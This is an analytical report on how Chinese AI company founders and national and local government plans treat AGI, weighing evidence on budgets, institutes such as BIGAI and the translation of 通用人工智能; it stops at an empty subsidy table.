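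In remarks carried by LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), Wu also estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people today and might eventually do 1,000 times as much as people. That would be growth of more than 33,000 times. There is no agreed way to measure thinking, so the figure is best read as a very optimistic sales forecast for computing. Wu drew a commercial conclusion from it and set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Goldman Sachs puts current capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts.

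### Moonshot and ByteDance

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has particularly emphasized context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In a February 2024 interview with the Chinese newsletter Overseas Unicorn, he argued that a model able to use a very long context without losing details would solve many of the problems people then saw in AI. Such a model, he said, could adapt to a user by reading their whole history, without further training. Yang was closer to Tang than to Liang on this point. He also expected AI to overcome the shortage of training data by improving itself, more than two years before Tang and Wu made self-improvement a prominent goal.

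ByteDance has said less about why it wants AGI, but it has organised part of its research around that goal. Its Seed team describes its purpose as finding new approaches to general intelligence. In January 2025 the team started Seed Edge, a programme for long-term research on AGI, including new ways for models to learn. Its researchers have their own computing resources and longer periods between performance reviews. ByteDance can easily afford this because it has a huge advertising business and doesn't have to keep persuading new shareholders to invest.

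### How the leaders differ

The table compares the three leaders in this section who have made the most prominent recent statements with Liang.

| Speaker | What AGI means | Expected route | Mention of the nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | The sum of all human intelligence, able to produce theories like relativity | Long tasks, systems of agents, models that train themselves | Yes, both national strategy and national security |
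| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Not defined in his letter | None given in his letter | None in his letter |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | The general cognitive abilities of a person, as a stage before superintelligence | Learning from people, acting for them, then self-improvement | Little; he talks mainly about industry and global demand |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | A model that keeps learning and can do whatever people do | Reasoning, agents, continual learning, self-improvement, then robots | Yes, he wants China to invent more and copy less |

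Their definitions differ so much that one company could announce AGI while another was still years away by its own standard. Wu would accept a model that took over most office work, whereas Tang would require a discovery comparable to the theory of relativity. They agree more about how to reach AGI, and Tang, Wu and Liang all expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI. American companies have the same idea, and *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic.

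Tang is the only one of the four who explicitly ties his company's work to the state. He wrote that AI must serve human well-being and national strategy, and he wants Zhipu to reach high enough to "guard national security". He also wrote that the height Zhipu reaches will belong to all humanity.

Tang's words are some evidence that Zhipu sees itself as part of a national effort, but he had good reasons to choose them even if it doesn't. Local governments own shares in Zhipu, and in July the company was seeking official approval to sell more shares in Shanghai. Yan didn't mention national strategy, but that is even weaker evidence of how MiniMax sees itself. He was writing a few lines to worried employees, who had little need to hear about national strategy, on a day when foreign sovereign wealth funds were buying the company's shares.

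### Doubts about the AGI talk

Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now leads an AI research institute at Tsinghua, says that most Chinese AI companies work on applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. Tang and Yan are now exceptions too, but the list is still short for a country with dozens of competitive developers. Zhang could be right about most of the industry even though a few of its strongest companies pursue AGI.

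The timing of the July letters is a more specific reason for doubt. After a company lists, its early investors usually have to hold their shares for a fixed period, called a lock-up. Zhipu's first large lock-up ended on 8 July and MiniMax's on 9 July, so both founders wrote just as important shareholders became free to sell. That gave the founders a motive to focus those shareholders on the distant future.

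This argument works better against Yan. *MiniMax创始人兼CEO闫俊杰发全员信* (陈, 2026) reported that 48.9% of MiniMax's shares came out of lock-up at once and the price fell 18% that day, even though most of the early investors had said they would keep their shares. Yan wrote his letter the next morning. The Next Web's *MiniMax's CEO won't take a salary until AGI* adds that the shares had lost about 80% since March and that the company was selling new ones at a discount. If Yan hoped to calm the market, he failed. The price fell almost 10% on the day of his letter and another 17% the following Monday, although the discounted sale may have caused some of that.

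Tang had no such emergency. Only about 6% of Zhipu's shares came out of lock-up, and the price rose by more than 13% that day, according to National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026). His problem was that Zhipu's share price was hard to justify. When he wrote, the stock market valued the company at HK$731 billion, more than 800 times its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan, while MiniMax was worth roughly 140 times its revenue. Zhipu's sales were growing very quickly, but its investors were plainly paying for something much larger than its existing business, and AGI is the largest prospect a founder can offer them.

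Zhipu's spending had been consistent with what Tang wrote, but it doesn't show that AGI is the reason for it. In 2025 the company spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development, more than four times its revenue, and lost 4.7 billion yuan. MiniMax spent US$253 million on research against revenue of US$79 million. A company that only wanted publicity could have spent far less. But any company that wants to sell a leading model has to spend heavily on research, and the coding skills that Tang's models would need to improve themselves are also what Zhipu's customers pay for. It would be better evidence if Zhipu gave up a profitable product for the sake of research. Tang's promise not to chase short-term income suggests it might, but that was only a plan when he made it.

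Alibaba has spent by far the most. According to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026), it announced a 380 billion yuan AI investment plan in February 2025 and had spent half of it by mid-2026. Alibaba is using the money for data centres that it can rent to customers even if superintelligence never arrives. In August 2026, Wu told investors that every way of making money from AI depends on computing centres, and that Alibaba had to build them to gain market share quickly.

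## What China's national plans say about AGI

Tang Jie wants Zhipu to serve national strategy, but the government has published very little about AGI. Of the six texts that set the main lines of national AI policy between 2017 and 2026, three use the phrase 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. It appears in a list of research topics in 2017, one sentence from the Politburo in 2023, and half a sentence of the 15th Five-Year Plan in 2026. None of these passages gives a date, a budget or a responsible ministry.

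### A research topic in 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 8 July 2017, with a notice asking every provincial government and ministry to "carefully implement" it. A plan like this is an instruction to lower officials, who turn it into their own programmes and budgets. It isn't a law and doesn't bind companies directly.

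According to the summary in MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*, the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation (世界主要人工智能创新中心) by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and more than 1 trillion in 2030.

AGI is not among these goals. The term appears in a list of basic research topics, which includes 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI"). *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, cites this line as evidence that the Party's idea of the frontier has always included AGI. One item in a list of research topics is not enough to show this. Most AI systems in 2017 did a single job, so a mathematician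 could have worked on methods that carry over from one task to another without aiming to match human intelligence.

### What Xi and the Politburo said

A few times a year the Politburo holds a study session. An expert lectures, Xi speaks, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. The Politburo doesn't allocate funding at these sessions, but officials repeat Xi's wording in their own plans for years.

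At the session of 31 October 2018, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" (战略性技术) and linked it to "winning the initiative in global technological competition" (赢得全球科技竞争主动权). He wanted China to lead in AI theory and urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" (无人区) at the edge of the field. But he was talking about AI in general rather than AGI specifically, and he used the 2017 plan's term, "new-generation AI" (新一代人工智能).

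On 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo said that officials should attach importance to developing general AI (通用人工智能), foster an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). It said this at one of its regular meetings on the economy, which guide policy for the following months, so the sentence probably carried more practical weight than a remark at a study session would have. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter, mistakenly places it at a study session. Still, by using 重视, the Politburo was only asking officials to take general AI seriously. When it reviewed the economy again in July, it spoke of "the safe development of AI" (人工智能安全发展), without the word for "general".

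At the study session of 25 April 2025, which also included the warning about risks, Xi's main instruction was to "emphasise application" (突出应用导向). He admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and key technologies. Using the language of mobilisation, he told officials to "concentrate forces to conquer" (集中力量攻克) high-end chips and basic software.

### The AI+ targets

Four months later, the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), dated 21 August and released on 26 August. The document is classed as "opinions" (意见), but OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, an American trade article, argues that it is more than advice and that everyone from ministries to companies has to comply. That is about right for ministries and provinces. The State Council addressed the opinions to them, put the planning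 agency, the NDRC, in charge of coordination, and told each region to carry them out in a way that suits local conditions (因地制宜). Its wording for companies is softer, and only "encourages" (鼓励) capable ones to build AI into their strategy.

The opinions give three dates:

- **2027:** new-generation smart devices, agents and similar applications reach a 普及率 (rate of adoption) above 70%.
- **2030:** the same rate passes 90%, and the "intelligent economy" becomes an important source of growth.
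- **2035:** China enters a new stage of the intelligent economy and intelligent society. There is no percentage for this date.

The State Council didn't define what its percentages measure. The 90% target would be easy to meet if it counts people with an AI-equipped phone, but very hard if it counts factories that use agents to run production. Local governments have adopted the figure anyway. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90% target for 2030 and adds a local target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry. Ministries have followed up with policies for individual sectors. MIIT (2026), for example, published opinions on AI in manufacturing with the NDRC, the internet regulator and other bodies.

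Analysts disagree about whether the opinions address AGI. Gong Ke, who runs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, told a Davos panel in January 2026 that a reader "cannot find any words talking about AGI" in them, or any about chips (transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*). The Jamestown article, by contrast, links the AI+ targets to AGI.

The Chinese text supports what Gong said about AGI. It does not contain 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) or any other term for AI that equals or surpasses people. Both numerical targets are about adoption, and China could meet them with models already on sale in 2025 if enough people used them. But Gong was wrong about chips, because item nine includes a promise to support 人工智能芯片攻坚创新, an all-out effort at innovation in AI chips.

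Jamestown has to base its case on vaguer passages. The State Council supports 多路径技术探索 ("exploring multiple technical paths") and new model architectures. It also encourages talented researchers to explore the "no man's land", a phrase Xi used in 2018. Such research could lead to AGI, and Liang Wenfeng also describes agents as a step toward it. But by that reasoning, almost any support for model research would be an AGI policy, even if the officials behind it had never considered AGI. Jamestown's broader argument that Beijing is pursuing both adoption and AGI needs evidence from outside this document.

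### A five-year plan with a law behind it

The 15th Five-Year Plan ranks higher than any programme for a single technology. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved it on 12 March 2026. The legislature passed a law the same day on how officials draw up and carry out such plans, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026).

AI is much more prominent in this plan than in the last one. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. AI Safety in China counted 30 in the new plan, presumably by a different method.

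Under the law, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full, ministries and local governments must set out how they will implement the plan, and their policies must fit its directions for industry. Central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks and projects. Progress on the plan is also an "important reference" (重要参考) for judging how well regions and ministries have done their duty. China Policy's *National Development Planning Law* describes the law as part of a wider effort to take discretion back from local governments and ministries. Companies have more freedom, since the plan is meant to "guide and regulate" (引导规范) what they do.

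One participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, argued that a five-year plan would commit state resources to AGI in a way the 2017 plan had not, because the promotion of provincial leaders usually depends on such plans. The law supports the general point. However, under the plan's final chapter, officials must divide up responsibility for binding targets and for work on public services, the environment and security, while for industrial development they are to create good conditions through policy and law. Inspectors can measure a province's forest cover, but they would struggle to judge whether it had explored AGI thoroughly enough.

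Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance. If so, the strength of the wording for each aim is one of the better clues to what the drafters want officials to do.

### "Explore development paths"

The plan's half sentence on AGI is in chapter 12, which covers computing power, algorithms and data. The plan first encourages innovation in multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, AI for robots, and swarm intelligence, then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". The table compares this wording with that used for other aims in the plan.

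| Aim | Chinese wording | English |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, basic software and other core technologies | 采取超常规措施……取得决定性突破 | Take extraordinary measures … achieve decisive breakthroughs |
| Spreading AI through the economy and society | 全面实施……抢占……制高点 | Fully implement … seize the commanding heights |
| Basic theory and core technologies of AI | 加快突破 | Speed up breakthroughs |
| Very large computing clusters | 论证建设 | Study the case for building |
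| AGI, or general-purpose AI | 探索……发展路径 | Explore development paths |

探索 ("explore") is a mild verb in a Chinese plan. This plan also uses it for spring and autumn school holidays, computing centres outside China, and rules on who owns works made by AI. In each case, it means trying an idea or working out the details before the government commits. A ministry could satisfy the instruction on AGI with a few research grants.

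Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests two reasons for the caution. Beijing may not be convinced that making current models larger is the only route to more general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The plan lists fusion, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and AI for robots as technologies that should become new sources of economic growth, but it doesn't list AGI. Because nobody has a working fusion power station either, AGI's absence is harder to explain by saying that planners can't set a target for something nobody knows how to build.

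Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, notes that the premier's work report, which went to the same session of the legislature, doesn't mention AGI. Because the work report sets priorities for a single year, she concludes that officials regard AGI as a longer-term goal.

The plan's best evidence of a stronger interest in AGI is the call, at the start of its passage on models, to speed up breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies. The chapter on research also lists AI first among the fields for strategic investment. Officials could fund AGI research under either heading without needing the half sentence, but they could also use both headings to fund better factory software.

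### AGI or general-purpose AI

Chinese state media used the stronger translation. Xinhua's English report on the draft plan, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), refers to exploring "development paths of artificial general intelligence". Trivium also translates the phrase as AGI, and calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI". In her view, 通用 describes a tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise humanlike intelligence. AI Safety in China accepts either translation but warns that the Chinese phrase doesn't necessarily carry the associations of the English "AGI".

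Trivium's "first" is hard to defend, since the State Council had used the same phrase in 2017. If the phrase means AGI in the new plan, a reader needs some reason to think it meant something else in the old one. In the online discussion, the person who had raised the alarm about the half sentence conceded that the earlier use changed things, but then argued that a five-year plan commits state resources. That argument is about the plan's importance and doesn't establish what the phrase means. A better reason is that, after ChatGPT, everyone in the industry knew that companies were trying to build AGI, and the drafters in 2026 must have known how people would read the phrase.

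The next sentence of the plan supports Costigan. It calls for the parallel development of 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models") and 行业专用模型 ("models for particular industries"), where 通用 clearly means "general-purpose". Chinese officials have also applied the full phrase, 通用人工智能, to technology that already exists. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote 通用人工智能, with large models as the leading example.

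But Costigan's translation is puzzling, because Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models and would not need to explore paths towards them. The plan also calls for companies to keep improving those models alongside specialised ones. The term therefore probably refers to something more general than today's models, but nothing in the plan suggests that it has to match people across most mental tasks, let alone surpass them.

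If the phrase does mean AGI, China's most authoritative planning document recognises the goal that Liang and Tang have set themselves. The two men could cite the document when they ask officials for a licence or a stock market listing, and a ministry could cite it to justify a research programme. But the document still wouldn't make AGI a national project, because its drafters didn't commit anyone to building it.

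If the term means general-purpose AI, the state is requesting more versatile tools in that half sentence, for the economy that AI+ is supposed to transform. Tang's machine that can produce a theory like relativity would then go far beyond the plan. The founders could pursue such a machine with the state's permission, but they couldn't claim the state had asked for it.

The choice of translation matters more abroad than inside China, where officials read the mild verb in the original Chinese. An American official who sees only Xinhua's English could conclude that China has formally entered a race to AGI, while one who reads Costigan would find a government that wants better software. Ministries usually write more detailed plans to carry out a five-year plan. If one of those plans defined 通用人工智能 by comparison with human abilities, or gave it its own budget, that would be much better evidence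 of what Beijing means than the half sentence.

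## The view that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy

Some analysts think Beijing is far more committed to AGI than the mild wording of its five-year plan suggests. They point to the institutes it supports, the programmes China's local governments run and the companies it can call on. Matthew Johnson made this case in an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation article, which traces official interest in AGI back to 2017. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied the institutes in more detail.

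### Johnson's argument

Johnson was answering commentators who took the AI+ programme as a sign that Beijing cares only about applications. He argues from three premises:

1. Frontier breakthroughs and adoption support each other. Adoption brings growth, profits and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China technology that it controls itself and open the way to AGI.
2. Local governments have had AGI programmes since 2020, and national bodies have since taken up the goal.
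3. Under what the Party calls the "new national system" (新型举国体制), state bodies, elite laboratories and companies work together towards goals the state sets. The state builds computing centres, funds research and writes standards. It expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put breakthroughs to use on a large scale.

He concludes that AGI is a top-priority project for the Party, and that adoption is part of the same project.

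If Johnson is right, the AI+ targets don't count against an AGI strategy, because a government pursuing AGI would also want AI used throughout industry. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that Beijing must choose between the two, but it makes his argument hard to test, because support for either research or applications would then count as evidence of an AGI strategy.

### Breakthroughs and adoption

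The two aims can help each other. Companies that sell AI to factories earn money for research, and the factories produce data that engineers can use to train better models. But that is just as true in the United States, so it isn't evidence of what Beijing wants.

Johnson relies on official phrases as evidence of Beijing's intentions, and some of them are too broad. In June 2025 MIIT told the bodies under it to coordinate 通用大模型 ("general large models") with models for particular industries. Johnson took this to mean that AGI was now built into national industrial strategy. But the same term in the five-year plan means general-purpose models, which were already on sale. ChinaTalk's staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, from early 2025, includes a similar example. A couple of months after the Politburo used the phrase 通用人工智能 in 2023, an article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily,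 contrasted it with specialised AI. The article discussed systems that can do several kinds of task, not machines that outthink people.

Those who think AGI is central to Beijing's strategy have a good reply in a February 2025 article in the same newspaper by Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that AI was in transition from "weak" to "strong". "Strong AI" is an older term for machines with humanlike intelligence, and it is much harder to interpret as meaning a versatile chatbot. Still, one scientist's article doesn't commit the government to anything. Johnson's premise about breakthroughs and adoption is true, but it doesn't show that Beijing has decided to build AGI.

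### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

Institutes are better evidence for this view than official language, because they require funding. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had spent 28 years in the United States, founded it with support from the city government and the ministries of science and education. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, it has room for 1,000 staff and is the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission.

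BIGAI clearly uses 通用人工智能 to mean AGI, since its July 2026 brochure gives "Artificial General Intelligence" as the term's international name. The institute wants to build an agent that can autonomously perceive, learn, make decisions, act and cooperate with others.

Zhu doesn't expect large language models to lead to AGI, because they use big data for the small task of predicting the next word. He wants "small data, big tasks", meaning an agent that learns from little data and finds its own work to do. His design combines U, which represents how the world and society work, with V, which represents what the agent values and drives its decisions. An agent that valued tidiness, for example, would pick a cup up off the floor without being told to.

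Zhu's demonstration is Tong Tong, a simulated girl. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he explained that his team began with a small room and a table of toys, then added a three-bedroom flat, a family, a kindergarten and eventually a town to make the tasks progressively harder. BIGAI puts Tong Tong at the level of a five- or six-year-old, based on a test it designed itself. Its brochure lists a feature in the journal Science among the institute's successes. BIGAI's web page for that feature, *AI gets a mind of its own*, discloses that BIGAI and a Peking University institute supported it.

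Zhu has told high-level state bodies that his project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. People who see AGI as central to Beijing's strategy often find this comparison striking, but it is Zhu's own estimate, given to officials whose support he needed.

### A city as a training ground

Wuhan, a large industrial city in central China, is the site of a more ambitious experiment. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces it to two projects. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" to bring AI into the city's industry and research. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

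The simulator contains a virtual society with millions of inhabitants. Its builders feed it data on individuals, groups and public services, then use it to estimate the long-term effects of a policy before officials adopt it. Zhu also mentions monitoring how people move through a city. Hannas and colleagues believe the developers have the larger aim of spreading AI services through Wuhan so that the AI can learn from the people using them and then provide better services. In that case adoption would itself be a way of training AGI, which is the strongest support available for Johnson's claim that adoption and AGI belong together.

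The evidence for this larger aim is thin. A simulator that forecasts crowds or rumours could be useful to a city government without approaching AGI. Hannas and colleagues also describe a planned national rollout, citing a local institute's motto about "serving the whole country" and China's habit of trying policies in one city first. This evidence makes a rollout plausible but doesn't show that one is planned.

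The main AI computing centre is also small. In September 2024 it had 400 petaflops, roughly what 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as is customary. Forecasts for the whole city in 2025 were 75 times higher, but they include the capacity of telecoms companies and a supercomputer for fields such as genetics and defence.

### Other routes to general AI

CSET's researchers think the institutes matter most because they might give China an alternative if language models stall. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects doubts about the models from senior Chinese scientists and reviews 63 papers, highlighting 24 that address the models' weaknesses. The researchers argue that American companies have committed almost entirely to language models, while China also supports AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns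 through a body. They compare this support to China's early state support for solar panels, which helped it dominate the world market.

The 24 papers are weaker evidence that China is hedging against language models than they first appear. Some are attempts to improve those models, including one on more efficient ways to adapt them. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that Western scientists make the same criticisms of language models. Some of the criticisms now look outdated, such as Zhu's claim that the models lack mathematical reasoning.

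They quote Tang Jie of Zhipu, among other scientists, as saying that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world", but none of the four parts of his 2026 plan for Zhipu is about giving AI a body. Zhu was still urging the industry to try other routes in a January 2025 interview, summarised in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), which suggests that most of the industry was not yet doing so.

Scientists at some state-backed institutes in China are sincerely trying to build AGI, and they started before the goal became popular. The state's support for these institutes is evidence against the claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

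### What local governments mean by AGI

Most of the local programmes in this table come from Johnson's article, and the Wuhan entry comes from Hannas and colleagues.

| Date | Place | Programme | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Beijing | BIGAI | Premises for 1,000 staff |
| 2021 | Wuhan | General AI platform | 400 petaflops by 2024 |
| May 2023 | Beijing | Measures to promote 通用人工智能 | No total budget given |
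| 2023 to 2025 | Anhui | Three-year plan, with a national competition | More than 300 teams; some subsidies worth millions of dollars |
| December 2023 | Inner Mongolia | "Tongzhi Cup" competition | More than 120 companies |
| April 2025 | Shanghai | Call for work in five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired AI | No total budget given |

Critics reply that local officials copy whatever term is in fashion. Only the two earliest entries predate ChatGPT. Inner Mongolia's competition took place in Ulanqab, a city with many data centres, which had reason to attract AI companies of any kind. ChinaTalk's sceptic also points out that the details of local plans mostly concern healthcare, government services and self-driving cars.

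The Beijing city government's terminology supports the critics. A year after its 通用人工智能 measures, the city had an "AI+" plan, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*, which covers uses from education to the power grid and censorship. By July 2026 the fashionable term was "AI agents", and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the city issued measures on those.

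But fashion doesn't fully explain the 2023 measures. One item, on "new paths" to general AI, calls for a unified theory, standards for rating and testing, and new programming languages. BIGAI was working on all three, so the city had probably adopted at least part of Zhu's research programme as policy. Johnson's premise about local governments therefore holds for Beijing and for Wuhan, though there is some doubt about Wuhan's aim. The competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia add little support for the premise.

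### Small budgets

If AGI were a top priority, it should be well funded. The Beijing Municipal Finance Bureau's *关于北京市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算的报告* (2026) sets aside 47.96 billion yuan for all science and technology, including national laboratories, basic research and science parks, and gives no separate figure for BIGAI. DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round alone was about twice that total.

The companies that have grown out of BIGAI's work are also small. According to BIGAI's brochure, the best funded has raised just over 1 billion yuan in total, and one designing a chip specifically for AGI has raised nearly 100 million. By comparison, GigaAI, a private start-up in the same field, raised 3.5 billion yuan between spring and early summer (Dou 2026, *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*).

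National programmes have been modest as well. ChinaTalk puts spending on the government's AI "megaproject" at about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. MIIT later invited proposals on 通用人工智能 in a funding round that also covered the metaverse, and asked for computing centres with 1,024 chips.

Beijing has larger sums available for AI in general. *Beijing Sets Up USD13.7 Billion Fund to Invest in AI, Robotics Startups* (Zhang, 2025) describes a city fund of up to 100 billion yuan. The fund runs for 15 years, which averages less than 7 billion yuan a year, and is meant for industrial projects as well as research. State-backed investors and Baidu also put more than 700 million yuan into the city's humanoid robot centre, according to Caixin's *Beijing Humanoid Robotics Hub Raises $100 Million in First Funding Round* (2026). Robots that learn from their surroundings might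 contribute to AGI, but investors can also make money from using them in warehouses.

Zhu's supporters could answer that his method is supposed to be cheap, since an approach that needs little data may not need huge computing centres, and universities already employ many of the researchers. Liang Wenfeng similarly thinks that continual learning needs ideas more than chips. The small budgets still make it hard to believe that Beijing considers AGI as important as the atomic bomb, though they don't prove that the institutes will fail or that officials are insincere.

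### Whether the companies belong to the project

Johnson's claim about mobilisation matters most for DeepSeek and Zhipu, but it has the weakest support. He cites Eddie Wu's September 2025 speech about superintelligence as a sign of what the Party-state now believes, but Wu was speaking for Alibaba, which had a commercial interest in selling computing power. Johnson also notes that the investment firm Shanda recruited a Tsinghua professor to start an AGI company, which he interprets as private money following Party priorities. Shanda could instead have been responding to DeepSeek's success.

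BIGAI describes its organisation as a "new national system". Under this arrangement, professors explore ideas at universities, BIGAI combines the results into one system, and joint laboratories with companies apply them. The customers and users named in its brochure include a power grid company, a builder of phone masts and six aluminium processors. The brochure also lists Alibaba's cloud business as a partner in a training scheme for managers and specialists, but it doesn't mention DeepSeek or Zhipu.

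In the March 2026 Geopolitechs interview, Zhu said that most company people who talk about AGI "haven't really done deep research" on it and use the term to raise money. He called that the wrong direction. If the state's AGI effort is in institutes like Zhu's, its method and funding differ from DeepSeek's. Evidence that Beijing supports BIGAI therefore doesn't show that Liang is working for Beijing.

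The separation is less clear for Zhipu, since Tang has also been a leading figure at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed institute. Johnson could also reply that the state doesn't need to give orders because it could take advantage of whichever company succeeds. That may well be true, but waiting to see which company succeeds is different from mobilising the companies.

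Without mobilisation, Johnson's argument supports the narrower conclusion that Beijing funds some AGI research as a long-term bet, mostly outside the best-known companies. He expected Beijing to do more, including setting stricter targets for computing power and model capability. But the five-year plan published five months later was cautious about both AGI and very large computing clusters.

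## The view that Beijing puts adoption before AGI

The small budgets and cautious wording that count against Johnson's argument are what one would expect if Beijing mainly wants AI to be useful throughout the economy. On this view, AGI is the goal of a few founders, whom the state tolerates and sometimes helps. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, made this case in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that the leadership has never made AGI a national target.

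### Why Beijing would prefer adoption

According to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's annual AI conference, superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Helping two hundred factories cut their costs may give a mayor something to report by the next review, while backing a laboratory as small as DeepSeek brings prestige but may take years to produce anything else.

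The same incentives can work against adoption, because AI that replaces workers threatens stability. Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that AI+ could succeed so quickly that graduates lose their prospects faster than the state can respond.

The leadership also distrusts speculative booms. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint. Many of China's new data centres stood unused, according to *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025), which mentions projects led by a maker of the flavouring MSG and by a textile manufacturer. A contributor to DigiChina's forum explains that the new five-year plan tries to stop local officials from building more like them. But a government that thought AGI was close would also want to avoid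 wasting chips, so this distrust isn't strong evidence about its view of AGI.

Chinese companies can't match American spending on chips. Brookings argues that they compete instead on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, where China's cheap manufacturing helps. For example, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself. China makes so many of the world's machines that it may gain more from putting decent AI in all of them than from having the best chatbot.

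China's chip shortage makes it hard to tell what Beijing would do with more chips. In a debate staged by ChinaTalk, the believer says Chinese companies would build huge clusters if they could. The sceptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small clusters, many of them underused. The sceptic argues that if anyone powerful had believed AGI was imminent, they would have gathered the chips in one place.

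The sceptic makes a similar point about Liang Wenfeng, who met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi in early 2025. Huawei, BYD and other hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang's meeting with Li was supposedly about the premier's annual report, in which Li later promised wide use of large models, along with AI phones and computers. If Liang argued for AGI at that meeting, he seems not to have succeeded.

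Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, repeats an audience member's question from a think-tank event. If Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, why would he tolerate even a slim American lead? Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, thinks Xi is more interested in spreading AI through the economy, and cites the emphasis on application at the Politburo's April 2025 study session. This is a good argument against the idea that Beijing expects AGI within a couple of years. But Xi may be worried and have few ways to slow the Americans down.

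### How a central target turns into local spending

Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher who used to report from China, describes programmes like AI+ as "call-and-response" (*China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*). The State Council announces a grand goal and lists hundreds of measures that might help. Ministries and local officials then look for ways to contribute, because visible activity brings better performance marks and faster promotion. Companies and investors pursue the resulting subsidies. After the 2017 AI plan, police in one Beijing district bought 2.75 million yuan of software for tracking people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI fund.

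Ministries also turn the general call for AI adoption into narrower plans. In October 2026 MIIT published one for the software industry, described in ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). By 2028 MIIT wants AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies, and 100 flagship applications for AI agents.

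Cities often pay their share in vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for computing or for an AI model. The examples below come from Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) and *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026), and from Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). E-Town is a development zone in Beijing.

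| Place and date | What the subsidy covers | Limit | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
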